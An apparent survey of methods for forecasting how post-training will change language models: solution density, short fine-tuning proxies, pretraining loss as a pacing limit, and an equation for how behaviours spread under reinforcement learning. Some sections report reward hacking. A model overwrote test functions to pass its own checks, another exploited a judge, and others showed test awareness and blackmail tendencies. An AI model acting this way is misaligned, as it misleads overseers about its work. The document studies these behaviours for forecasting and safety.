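All post-training changes a model's weights, so a developer could learn something by making small changes to them and testing the result. *Neural Thickets* (2026) defines solution density as the proportion of small random changes to a pretrained model's weights that improve its performance on a task. If 30 out of 1,000 randomly altered copies do better than the original, the density is 3%.

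Two checkpoints with the same score can have different densities, and more small changes would improve the one with the higher density. In principle, density could distinguish between checkpoints like the six copies above. *Neural Thickets* also examines whether the improved copies are specialists or generalists, because a change that helps with one task may hurt others.

The measure requires many evaluations but no training. It is limited as a forecast because real training follows a gradient, which may lead to improvements that random weight changes almost never reach. A low density therefore doesn't necessarily mean that training will produce a small gain.

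### A short fine-tuning run as a test

Base scores are especially unhelpful for predicting how well a model will work as an agent, because a base model cannot yet follow the instructions and call the tools that agent benchmarks require. In work on NVIDIA's Nemotron models, Singhal, Jennings and colleagues looked for substitutes that a base model could handle (*Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training*, 2026). One was the model's loss, in bits per byte, on code and on records of agents at work. In another, LoCoDiff, the model reconstructs a file from its edit history, and in a third, RepoBench, it completes code that depends on other files.

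All of these measures improved with mid-training, but they did not track post-training results closely enough to guide the choice of recipe. The researchers scored only the decisive steps in the agent records because those scores correlated best with later results, but the correlation was still too weak for this purpose.

They instead used a short supervised fine-tuning run of 33 billion tokens as a proxy for the full run of 100 billion. In one experiment, they mid-trained Nemotron 3.5 Lightning on 100 billion tokens of mostly software-engineering data, once with records of agents and once without. The table shows the differences in pass@1, in points, after short and full fine-tuning.

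| Comparison | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Multilingual | Terminal-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| With agent records, against no mid-training | +0.8 → +3.8 | +8.2 → +3.7 | −2.0 → +2.2 |
| Without agent records, against no mid-training | −1.0 → +0.8 | −0.2 → +1.2 | −2.3 → −4.4 |
| With agent records, against without | +1.8 → +3.0 | +8.4 → +2.5 | +0.3 → +6.6 |

Singhal and colleagues conclude that gains seen after short fine-tuning carry over to full fine-tuning. The table supports this for the choice between the two mid-training mixtures, since on all three benchmarks the mixture that scored higher after short fine-tuning also scored higher after full fine-tuning. Short fine-tuning was a less reliable test of whether mid-training helped at all, because three of the six differences in the first two rows changed sign. Two of those three were differences of a point or less, and the other was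 on Terminal-Bench, which the researchers describe as noisier. The short test also predicted the size of the differences poorly.

The test takes little compute only in comparison with full fine-tuning. It uses 33 billion tokens, a third of the full fine-tuning budget, while 801's developers used 6.3 billion tokens per pass. Both teams also stopped at supervised fine-tuning in these comparisons, which is a weakness because Kang and colleagues found that the best supervised checkpoint is not always the best one after reinforcement learning.

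### Learning aptitude

A short test gives a single score, but two models can also differ in how quickly they improve with more data. *No Second Run* measures this as "learning aptitude". The developers fine-tune each model on the same data for one type of task, test it at intervals, and fit a line to the scores:

score(N) = b + k × log₁₀(N / N₀)

N is the amount of fine-tuning data, counted in training steps, and N₀ is the amount at the first test. The intercept b is the fitted score at that point, and the slope k is the number of points gained for each tenfold increase in data. Rearranging the formula gives the data needed to reach a target score s:

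N needed = N₀ × 10^((s − b) / k)

On BFCL, a test of whether models call software functions correctly, 801 scored 31.3 at step 55 and had a slope of 8.62, while Qwen3-30B-A3B scored 40.0 and had a slope of 3.33. If we take the first scores as the intercepts, 801 should need about 4,700 steps to reach a score of 48, and Qwen3 about 13,500. 801 would overtake Qwen3 at around step 2,450.

In the experiment, 801 was ahead at every shared test from step 697 onward, and it finished at 48.7 against 46.3 after 3,485 steps. Someone choosing by the first scores alone would have picked the wrong model for a long fine-tuning run. But the early overtaking also shows how sensitive these forecasts are to the intercept, because the target is in an exponent. The developers fitted their intercepts to all the tests, which should work better than using the first score.

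The developers fitted each line to the complete run, so its slope is not yet a forecast. To make a forecast, a team would have to fit the line to the first few tests, when scores may not follow a straight line. On the software benchmark SWE-bench Pro, Qwen3 scored zero on its first three tests before it began to improve. Its fitted slope was 5.03, compared with 9.15 for 801, which started at 27.0.

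A steep slope may also reflect what the model saw in pretraining. In the last stage of 801's pretraining, 15% of the data consisted of records of agents at work, so fine-tuning for such tasks could build on what the model had already learned. The slope would still be just as useful for choosing a model, but aptitude for one type of task would be weak evidence of aptitude for another. The developers have used slopes to compare different models, and leave applying the method to checkpoints from the same run to future work.

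### Why model families respond differently

Identical training can produce very different gains in different families of models. The developers of 801 fine-tuned six base models on the same Tiny-SFT data. On the average of 13 benchmarks, the models ranked in the same order after fine-tuning as before, although the base and fine-tuned tests only partly overlapped. The order was again easy to predict because the base averages were widely spread, from 56 to 77. On five more specialised tests, including long documents and factual recall, the rank correlation with the base average was only 0.6.

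MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning that they ran both before and after fine-tuning, gives a less tidy picture.

| Model | Base score | After the same fine-tuning | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 69.1 | 79.2 | 10.1 |
| 801-30B-A3B | 68.4 | 80.0 | 11.6 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 67.0 | 82.1 | 15.1 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 59.3 | 76.6 | 17.3 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 45.2 | 77.4 | 32.2 |
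| Gemma 4 26B-A4B | 43.6 | 72.6 | 29.1 |

Qwen3 started 14 points behind Nemotron 3 Nano and finished slightly ahead. The base test probably understated Qwen3's ability, since 6 billion tokens of fine-tuning are unlikely to have improved Qwen3 so much more.

Answer format is one way this can happen. The base test gave no solved examples and counted only an exact match, so a model that knew the answer could still lose the mark by presenting it differently. The developers found that the same checkpoint of 801 could get very different scores on one benchmark depending on how they asked the questions. On the programming test HumanEval, the way of asking that gave the highest score even changed during pretraining. When they follow a run, they therefore test each checkpoint in every available way and keep the highest score.

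A base model's reasoning habits also affect how much it gains from further training. Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, trained Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B with identical reinforcement learning on Countdown, a game of combining numbers to reach a target. Qwen improved far more. Before this training, it already tended to check its work and abandon failing approaches, while Llama seldom did either.

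To test whether these habits were the cause, the researchers first fine-tuned Llama on examples that displayed them. Llama then improved about as much as Qwen had. Examples with wrong answers worked about as well as correct ones, as long as they showed the same habits. An accuracy score taken before training would not have shown this difference, because it measures how many answers are right, not how the model looks for them.

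Model families also differ in how much they gain from rewards unrelated to correctness. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO using random rewards. Its MATH-500 score rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points when correct answers were rewarded. Rewarding any answer in the right format, right or wrong, added 13.8 points. Similar rewards did little for Llama and Olmo models.

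Random rewards cannot teach mathematics, so the gain must have come from something the model could already do. Shao and colleagues point to its tendency to reason by writing code, which was associated with higher accuracy and became more common during training. They trace the effect to GRPO's limit on the size of each update, which can favour whatever the model already does most. A large gain in one model family may therefore be a poor guide to how much the same training would help another.

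Another explanation is contamination, the presence of test questions in the training data. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH-500 question. It reproduced the rest word for word more than half of the time, while a Llama model rarely could. If a model has seen the questions, both its base score and its gain may partly measure how well it recalls them. When Wu and colleagues repeated the reinforcement learning on newly generated arithmetic problems, which no model could have memorised, correct rewards still produced steady improvement but random ones did not.

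## Does pretraining loss track the capability of frontier models?

Pretraining loss tracks the capability of frontier models only loosely. Among Anthropic's 2026 models, those with lower loss have almost always been more capable. But OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 have nearly the same loss and are 22 points apart on a capability index, a larger gap than the 16 points between Anthropic's best models of June and November 2026. The loss figures come from curves that the two companies published in November and December 2026, while disagreeing about whether loss should set a limit on development. Developers normally keep such curves secret.

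### OpenAI's proposal

In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki argued that intelligence in AI comes from one simple process, training a model to compress a very large body of text, and that most AI techniques only harness that intelligence. Compressing text is equivalent to predicting it. If a model gives the next token a probability p, an ideal compressor needs −log₂ p bits to store that token, so dividing the pretraining loss by 0.693 (the natural logarithm of 2) gives the average number of bits per token.

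Pachocki therefore wants developers to compare models by their loss or, equivalently, by perplexity. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a detailed Chinese account of the exchange, lists his reasons. Loss covers a broad range of abilities in one number and reaches its limit more slowly than a benchmark score. It may serve as a warning of abilities that nobody has thought to test. Developers can also measure it before reinforcement learning, which may carry risks of its own.

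OpenAI measures its models' loss on code from its private codebase, which it keeps out of training. In a discussion quoted in the notes *GPT 4.5*, OpenAI staff called this code their best held-out test and joked that a model is its loss on that code. According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), the loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, and models began solving open mathematical problems when it reached about 0.76. GPT-6.2 Astra has a loss of 0.761, and an unreleased model from November 2026 has 0.732.

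Pachocki expects further transformative abilities when the loss reaches 0.68 to 0.70, or about one bit per token, but doesn't know what they will be. OpenAI may reach that range soon. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for the evaluation group METR, found that OpenAI's loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that. At the faster rate, the loss would fall from 0.732 to 0.70 in two and a half months and to 0.68 in four.

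He also expects current alignment audits to work less well in that range, and models to notice more often that they are being tested. He proposes "common limits" based on loss and other measurements. Developers would commit not to cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a specific milestone, such as a successor to today's monitoring of models' written reasoning.

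*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) lists four weaknesses that Pachocki himself names. Losses are hard to compare between companies, a loss value does not correspond to any particular test of a dangerous ability, and it leaves out every advance made after pretraining. The lowest possible loss is also unknown, though it must be above zero because some text, such as an arbitrary variable name in code, is unpredictable.

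### Models with equal loss and unequal capability

In a reply on 4 December, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But he objects to using loss alone as the basis for a limit, first because it cannot reflect what reinforcement learning adds.

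To show how much that is, he uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into a single number. As the reference note *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explains, the index relies on item response theory, a statistical method that places models and benchmarks on one scale. A common form of it is:

expected benchmark score = σ(k × (model's capability − benchmark's difficulty))

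Here σ is the logistic function from the DPO loss, and k sets how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. On an invented benchmark with a difficulty of 140 and a k of 0.1, a model with an index of 127 would score 21%, and one with an index of 149 would score 71%. The fit finds the capabilities and difficulties that best explain all the scores together, so models can be tested on different benchmarks and still get comparable values. Anthropic's version uses about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, according to *Epoch AI*, a companion note, so its values are not directly comparable with the public ones.

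Kaplan's examples, with the values that 机器之心 gives, are:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

Anthropic's Sonnet models gained 10.5 points in capability over eight months with no change in pretraining loss. OpenAI's models gained 15.5 points from GPT-4o to o1 at the same loss, and 22 points from GPT-4o to o3 while the loss fell by only 0.002. A limit set at a pretraining loss of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which is 12 points more capable.

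Most of these gaps are too large to be noise. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives Gemini 3 Pro a score of 154.0 on the public index, with an interval from 151.5 to 158.4. If Anthropic's version is about as precise, the 2.9-point gap between Claude 3.5 and 3.6 Sonnet could be due to chance, but the gaps of 10 points or more are probably real.

Seven models are enough to refute the idea that models with the same pretraining loss have the same capability. But because these seven were chosen to make a point, they can't show how much capability usually varies at a given loss. They also don't prove that reinforcement learning produced every one of these gains, since better supervised examples could have contributed, particularly to the Sonnet models.

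The same table also includes GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, and here the model with the lower loss is 10 points more capable. Neither model had the extensive reinforcement learning on reasoning that produced o1 and o3, so loss may still rank models correctly when their post-training is similar, as it did for the chess models that shared a recipe.

### Evidence from more models

Anthropic's recent models provide stronger evidence than Kaplan's examples that pretraining loss tracks capability. The table lists seven from 2026, including three that Anthropic has not released.

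| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Fable 5.1 | 0.248 | 174.6 |
| Opus 5.5 | 0.243 | 177.4 |
| Internal model, August | 0.238 | 175.8 |
| Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Internal model, September | 0.231 | 181.8 |
| Internal model, November | 0.225 | 186.3 |

Ranking the models by loss gives the same order as ranking them by capability, except for one swapped neighbouring pair, and the rank correlation is 0.96. However, Anthropic was presumably improving its post-training during the same months, so later models would have both a better base and better reinforcement learning. The table doesn't show how much each contributed to capability.

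Ivanov (2026), in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, tried to separate the effect of pretraining loss from that of release date. He measured the loss of the base models behind 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. A linear regression on the base model's loss and the finished model's release date explained 90% of the variance in a public capability index.

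At a fixed loss, the index rose by 6.9 points a year (95% interval 4.8 to 9.0). The best open-weight models improved by 13.3 points a year overall, which suggests that loss accounts for about half of their progress. This test is more systematic than comparing a few chosen pairs. However, it uses release date as a proxy for everything else that changed over those 18 months, and Ivanov doesn't know whether the result holds for the leading closed models.

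The relationship between pretraining loss and capability has varied greatly across OpenAI's models. The index rose by 22 points from GPT-4o to o3 and by another 27 from o3 to GPT-6.2 Astra, but loss fell about seventy times as much in the later period. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), a post on the blog Don't Worry About the Vase, points out that loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. Yet Epoch AI found that growth in the best public index score sped up by 90% in April 2024, roughly when reasoning models appeared. In 2026, loss fell much faster, but growth in the index did not speed up comparably.

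There are several possible explanations for the gap between OpenAI's perplexity and capability measures. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's hypothesis that models differ in how well they use additional output tokens. If so, a model could have a better base and still gain less from writing at length.

In *gw's Shortform*, the forum user gw (2026) offers a simpler explanation for the sudden fall in loss, which is that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and the delayed improvements then arrived together. If so, the recent rate of 0.156 a year may not last, and a forecast of when OpenAI will reach 0.70 could be too early.

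### Why companies cannot compare their losses

The losses of Fable 5.2 (0.237) and GPT-6.2 Astra (0.761) don't show that Anthropic's base model predicts text three times as well. The finished models score close together on Anthropic's index, at 179.4 and 176.4. Even this small difference is uncertain, because Anthropic tested its own model in its best internal configuration and OpenAI's in its public one.

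Each company tests its models on its own code, and some code is easier to predict. The companies also use different tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens. Suppose two models predict a line of code equally well, each with a total loss of 6. If one company's tokenizer splits the line into 8 tokens and the other's splits it into 24, the losses per token are 0.75 and 0.25.

Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, notes that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word, so a shared limit on loss per token would make its models look much closer to the limit than OpenAI's. The remedy is to divide the total error by something that does not depend on the tokenizer, such as the number of bytes:

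loss per byte = loss per token × number of tokens / number of bytes

With this adjustment, both models in the example would have the same loss. Ivanov made a similar adjustment, and OpenAI employees replied to the criticism by saying that it would not be difficult.

The companies would also need a common test text. Larsen and colleagues think an outside organisation could produce one fairly easily. The text would have to stay secret, because a model trained on it would get a misleadingly low loss. For now, as Kaplan says, only the shapes of the two companies' curves are comparable.

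Even a single company's curve can be hard to interpret. OpenAI changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Don't Worry About the Vase warns that the published figures may not correct for this. Kaplan's OpenAI examples all come from after the change. The philosopher Toby Ord suggested that the recent fall might reflect more emphasis on code in training rather than a general improvement. Ivanov's results make this less of a worry, since he got nearly the same answer with web text as with code.

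### Loss as a limit on development

The usual alternative to a limit on loss is a limit on training compute, which Kaplan considers a much poorer guide to capability. Two AI safety laws, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, use a threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Most Claude models released in 2026 were trained with less compute than that, including some that were the most capable models available when they came out.

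A developer could easily evade a limit on loss by making its base model look worse. Suppose a model gives the correct next token a probability of 60% every time, for a loss of 0.51. If the developer flattens the model's probabilities so that the correct token gets 40%, the loss rises to 0.92, although the model may still rank the same token first. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) analyses how confidence affects perplexity and shows that the model with the lower perplexity is not always the more accurate one.

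In a more extreme example from Larsen and colleagues, a model that never produces the letter Z would have infinite perplexity on ordinary text, because it gives some correct tokens a probability of zero, but it could still be extremely capable. Auditors would spot that trick at once, but other changes have legitimate uses, which makes it harder to say what counts as cheating. Kaplan's examples include training with a different objective and changing how the learning rate falls at the end of pretraining. *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* recommends skipping that fall because the model then performs better after fine-tuning.

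Kaplan adds that raising the loss costs a company almost nothing, because customers never use the base model. To lower a model's score on a capability index, the company would have to sell a worse product or falsify its results. This is a good reason to include tests of the finished model in any limit, although those tests come later and so give less warning.

Larsen and colleagues, who work at the AI Futures Project, nevertheless support a limit on loss, even on its own, provided that a reasonable outside organisation enforces it. In the simple version they examined, companies agree not to train models with a lower loss for at least the next few months. They think this would slow progress, though less effectively than other proposals, and that the companies could amend the rule as they found ways around it. If Ivanov's estimate applies to the leading companies, a limit on loss could at most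 halve the speed of progress.

Larsen and colleagues' main reservation is that researchers would keep finding better training methods during the pause, and a company that later broke the limit could use all of them at once. Competitors could also steal the unused methods. Larsen and colleagues would therefore prefer to restrict research on pretraining methods as well. They also consider it plausible that today's base models are already good enough for post-training alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher, which could then help build stronger systems despite the limit.

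Kaplan's more serious objection to limiting pretraining alone is that companies would put more reinforcement learning into smaller base models, which he told The Rupture Brief "may be a more dangerous path." Anthropic trains its models in thousands of reinforcement learning environments, and a flawed reward in even one can teach a model to pursue high scores instead of doing what its developers intended.

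Kaplan's evidence comes from four models that went through post-training together. The models with larger and stronger bases behaved better in an automated audit for misaligned behaviour, where lower scores are better. Haiku 5.5 scored 3.19, Sonnet 5.5 scored 3.10, Opus 5.5 scored 2.79 and Fable 5.2 scored 2.67. Kaplan calls this preliminary, partly because Fable 5.2 was also the most aware of being tested and may have behaved better for that reason.

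The comparison also does not test the choice that a limit would create between a stronger base model and more reinforcement learning. To test that, Anthropic would have to compare two equally capable models that differ in this way. The stronger base model could pose its own risk, because OpenAI found that models with lower loss can do more tasks without writing out their reasoning, which leaves less for a monitor to read. Kaplan accepts this but expects better base models to produce better monitors too.

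## Can a model's later behaviour be forecast from its supervised checkpoint?

If later training neither rewards nor penalises a behaviour, the finished model will probably show it about as often as its supervised checkpoint did. If later training does reward or penalise it, the forecast must also account for the reward, and Reflection has published a method for this. Neither forecast works for a behaviour too rare to appear when developers test the checkpoint. In one experiment, such a behaviour rose from under 0.1% of answers to 79% during a single reinforcement learning run.

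### Ability and tendency

A benchmark score measures what a model can do, but the model's behaviour also depends on its tendencies, meaning how often it does something unprompted. Two models may both be able to cheat on a programming test, but one may cheat in one attempt in a thousand and the other in most attempts. A few successes in many attempts are enough to show that a model has an ability, including a dangerous one, while measuring a tendency requires counting how often the behaviour appears in ordinary use. Reinforcement learning can change that frequency a great deal without teaching the model new abilities.

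### How much supervised fine-tuning settles

Reflection cites two industry reports for the view that most safety-relevant behaviour is already in place after supervised fine-tuning. The first is Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties*, from June 2026. The researchers applied only Gemini's supervised fine-tuning to the pretrained versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, then compared the resulting models with the production models. The tests covered ethical dilemmas, awareness of being tested, unsafe answers, needless refusals and cheating on a programming task. The researchers also ran both sets of models on 50,000 anonymised user prompts.

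The supervised and production models scored similarly on these tests. The researchers had not expected this, and warn that it may not hold for other model families or future versions of Gemini. Readers of Google DeepMind's post suggested two other explanations. The company's safety training by reinforcement learning may have been too weak to change much, or the tests may have missed the traits it did change.

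The supervised examples may also carry the effects of earlier reinforcement learning. To teach Beam to decline questions it could not answer, Reflection used answers from an older Beam checkpoint that had already been trained to do this with reinforcement learning. A supervised checkpoint trained on such answers will resemble a finished model partly because it is imitating a model that has already been through reinforcement learning.

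Developers can't easily filter out traits that a model inherits from the model that wrote its supervised training examples. Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail?* reports that removing examples with undesirable properties often works surprisingly poorly. It examines three traits that seem to be inherited this way, including negative emotion and a willingness to blackmail in a contrived test. Developers therefore need to test the supervised checkpoint itself, even if its training data looks clean.

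The second report, Cairns's *SFT Also Drives Safety Eval Results in Olmo 3* (2026), extends the claim to an open model. Published scores for the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Instruct model fit this claim. It scored 89.5% on safety after supervised fine-tuning, 89.9% after DPO and 87.6% in its final version, according to Wizwand's *Safety on Safety Evaluation Suite*.

Some individual behaviours changed much more than the overall score. *Tracing eval awareness emergence through training of Olmo 3* (2026) tracked how often the model mentioned that it might be in a test. Supervised fine-tuning raised this rate substantially, DPO lowered it sharply, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards raised it again. Ai2, Olmo's developer, describes experiments by the company Goodfire in which preference training made the model more likely to comply with harmful requests. A stable safety average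 is therefore poor evidence that a particular behaviour hasn't changed.

### From under 0.1% to 79%

Reflection cites Wong, Engels and Nanda (2025), *Steering RL Training*, as evidence of large changes after the supervised stage. They trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on programming problems that had a loophole in the test system. A function called run_tests() checked each program, but the model could replace the real tests by writing its own version of the function. The prompt included the function's name but did not mention that the model could do this.

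Before training, the model cheated or tried to cheat in 0.09% of its answers. In every run it found the loophole within about 80 to 100 steps. After 200 steps, about 79% of its answers passed only its own tests, and another 14% contained a correct program but replaced the tests anyway. Wong and colleagues varied the function's name during evaluation, so the model had not simply memorised one phrase.

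The same model, trained on the same problems without the loophole, cheated in about 0% of answers. Both runs started from the same checkpoint, so no one could have predicted the difference from measurements of that checkpoint alone. A forecaster would also have needed to know what the reward would favour.

### Beam's equation for a behaviour

Reflection's equation describes how training changes p, the share of answers that show a behaviour. The behaviour's log-odds, L = ln(p/(1 − p)), are zero when p is 50% and −2.94 when p is 5%.

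GRPO pushes the model towards each answer in proportion to its advantage, which Reflection divides by the group's standard deviation. If answers with the behaviour have an average advantage of a, then in each batch:

change in the behaviour's log-weight = κη × p × a

The log-weight is the logarithm of the behaviour's weight before the model scales its probabilities to add up to 1. The constant κη describes how fast a training recipe changes the model.

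The remaining answers make up a share 1 − p and have average advantage b. Advantages average to zero, so p × a + (1 − p) × b = 0. The log-weight of the alternatives therefore changes by κη × (1 − p) × b, which equals −κη × p × a. The log-odds are the difference between the two log-weights, so they change by 2κη × p × a.

Now let g be the behaviour's selective advantage, the number of within-group standard deviations by which its rewards exceed those of the alternatives. Then g = a − b, and the zero average gives a = (1 − p) × g. Substituting this gives Reflection's equation, in which t counts batches:

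dL/dt ≈ 2κη × g × p(1 − p)

A behaviour becomes more common if g is positive and less common if g is negative. If g is close to zero, the behaviour stays about as common as it was after supervised fine-tuning. Industry reports and Wong and colleagues could therefore both be right, since many behaviours may have little effect on the reward, while the loophole had a very large effect.

Reflection borrowed the idea from population genetics, where similar equations describe how a trait spreads. To use it, a developer scores a few dozen groups of answers from the supervised checkpoint to get the starting values of p and g. The developer fits κη on one completed run and reuses that value for later runs.

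### Two behaviours that start at 5%

Suppose a supervised checkpoint admits uncertainty in 5% of its answers and flatters the user in another 5%. The reward favours admitting uncertainty, with a g of +1, and penalises flattery, with a g of −1. Let κη be 0.05, and assume that g stays constant. The first batch changes the log-odds of the two behaviours by equal and opposite amounts, 2 × 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.95, or about 0.005. Solving the equation gives these shares of answers:

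| Training batches | Admits uncertainty (rewarded) | Flatters the user (penalised) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 5% |
| 100 | 8.9% | 3.4% |
| 200 | 25% | 2.6% |
| 300 | 76% | 2.1% |
| 400 | 91% | 1.7% |

A forecast based only on the supervised checkpoint would have been the same for both behaviours. The rewarded behaviour spreads slowly at first and then quickly, because GRPO has more examples to reinforce as the behaviour becomes more common. The penalised behaviour declines more and more slowly, because the model produces fewer examples to penalise. After 400 batches, the penalised behaviour still appears in about one answer in sixty.

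The direction of change is easier to forecast than its timing. With thirty groups of sixteen answers, or 480 in total, a measured prevalence of 5% has a standard error of at least one percentage point. The rewarded behaviour would reach half of all answers after about 390 batches if the true prevalence were 3%, but after about 180 if it were 7%.

### The test on 318 runs

Reflection tested a related equation for the reward itself:

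dR/dt = κη × σ_R

R is the average reward and σ_R is the standard deviation of rewards within a group. Reflection divides the advantages by σ_R, so the average product of reward and advantage is σ_R²/σ_R, or σ_R. With right-or-wrong rewards, σ_R is 0.5 if the model solves a problem half the time and 0.22 if it solves it 5% of the time.

The equation forecast how much each component of the reward would rise from the supervised checkpoint. Across 318 post-training runs, with κη fitted on only one of them, its forecasts correlated at 0.79 with the gains Reflection then measured. The pass@k ceiling alone, which is how far the reward could rise if the model always gave its best answer, correlated at 0.46.

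This is strong evidence by the standards of the field, because gains are harder to forecast than final scores and 318 runs is a large sample. But the runs all come from one developer, so the method may work less well with other models and recipes. The forecasts could also be consistently too high or too low despite a high correlation. And a rising reward did not always mean better answers. Under Beam's first recipe, the reward rose while the model's preference rating collapsed.

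The evidence for the behaviour equation is weaker. Reflection says the equation correctly predicted whether misbehaviours would become more or less common under different reward functions, but it gives no correlation for these forecasts. Reflection used the forecasts to choose data filters and reward changes that would suppress unwanted habits. The two habits it names, heavy use of templates and unnecessary formatting, are much milder than cheating or deception.

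### What the forecast cannot see

If a behaviour never appears in the sampled answers, the measured p is zero and the equation predicts that p will stay at zero. But finding no examples in 480 answers is consistent with a true rate of up to about 0.6%. Wong and colleagues measured a 0.09% rate of cheating or attempted cheating before training. At that rate, 480 independent answers would contain no examples about two times in three.

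Reinforcement learning samples far more answers than such a test. Wong and colleagues trained on batches of 256, so a rate of 0.09% would have produced about 18 attempts to exploit the loophole in the first 80 steps, even if the rate had not risen. The equation also suggests that a developer watching the run would get little warning. If g is constant, a behaviour that starts at 0.09% would reach only 0.18% halfway to the point where it appears in half of all answers.

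Reflection used the same principle to make a rare behaviour more common. Beam's initial policy seldom declined to answer a factual question, so reinforcement learning had few such responses to reward. Reflection therefore fine-tuned the model on a set made up of about two-thirds examples of declining to answer and one-third correct answers. It then used reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0.5 for declining and 0 for a wrong answer, and the model made fewer confident errors.

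This reward also shows why one value of g may be too simple. If the model has a 20% chance of answering a question correctly, declining earns 0.3 more than trying, on average. If the chance is 90%, declining earns 0.4 less. A single average for declining could be near zero and so predict no change, even though training makes declining more common on hard questions and less common on easy ones.

Reflection's forecasts also cover only misbehaviours that its graders detect. An earlier version of the reward for factual questions had five levels and gave a higher reward to confident correct answers than to hedged ones. The judge inferred confidence from the wording, and Beam learned to exploit this. A developer who used the same judge to count bad answers would have counted some of them as good, and so would have got both p and g wrong.

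The equation also treats one behaviour at a time, although training can change several together. Wong and colleagues tried two ways to stop the cheating, both using a perfect detector. Penalising each answer that cheated kept cheating at about 0%. The other method left those answers out of training, so training couldn't directly reinforce or discourage them. Cheating still rose to 0.9%, because correct answers that also replaced the tests continued to earn rewards and became more common.

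The result can also depend on chance. When Wong and colleagues penalised cheating with a detector that was right only 90% of the time, only one of three runs from the same starting model learned to cheat. A forecast of the average cheating rate, 15%, would not have described any of the runs well.

### Opinions on contested questions

A model's opinions are a good test of the equation's prediction for g near zero, because people who rate answers for helpfulness are often not choosing between opinions. *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) tracked the opinions of four base models during post-training: Llama 3 with 3 and 8 billion parameters, and Qwen3 with 4 and 8 billion.

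The researchers wrote 550 questions, 50 on each of 11 topics such as immigration and abortion, based on prompts from people in 75 countries. They sampled five answers to each question at many points in training, and GPT-4o judged whether each answer supported, opposed or stayed neutral on the topic. Two of them checked 100 of these judgements and agreed with 92%. They measured a model's values on a topic as the average probability of each stance. This captures the opinions a model expresses, which may differ from how it would act.

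Supervised fine-tuning changed these opinions quickly, and the direction depended on the data. Training Llama 3B on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, raised the share of neutral answers on immigration by 38 points, and the change was nearly complete after 9% of the training. Alpaca, a set of artificial instructions, left neutrality almost unchanged and raised support by 15 points. Both results matched the datasets, as 72% of the relevant examples in WildChat were neutral and 67% of those in Alpaca were supportive. Developers usually choose such data to teach a model to follow instructions, and may not realise that it also affects the model's opinions.

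Bhatia and colleagues then continued training with PPO, DPO and SimPO on two standard preference datasets, and concluded that this changed the models' values little or not at all. Their figures for one dataset, UltraFeedback, show somewhat larger changes than that. The table lists the change in the share of neutral answers, in percentage points.

| Topic | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | −5 | −13 | −10 |
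| Immigration | −10 | −12 | −17 |
| Climate change | −18 | −10 | −24 |

All nine changes are smaller than the 38-point change from supervised fine-tuning, but all are in the same direction, and the largest would matter to a developer who wanted a neutral model. The supervised checkpoint gave a reasonable first forecast of the final opinions but consistently overstated their neutrality.

Bhatia and colleagues attribute the limited change to what they call a small value gap. In most preference pairs, the chosen and rejected responses took similar positions and differed mainly in style. To test this explanation, they built 9,453 pairs in which one response supported a position and the other opposed it.

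With these pairs, DPO greatly increased support for immigration when the supervised model already leaned towards it. When the pairs favoured opposition, DPO moved the model only part of the way towards it. SimPO caused smaller changes, and PPO left opinions almost as they were, probably because it penalises moving away from the supervised model. So the preference data determines whether opinions change, and the algorithm affects how much.

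Developers can sometimes use the preference data to forecast how training will change a model before they run it. *Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?* (2026) compared the activations that DPO examples produced inside Olmo 3 7B with directions representing particular values. The changes in values predicted from this comparison had a rank correlation of 0.74 with the actual changes during DPO. But most of the actual change came from the model refusing fewer requests, so the method may have detected a single shift in refusals rather than many separate changes in values. Goodfire also uses preference data to predict which behaviours training will strengthen.

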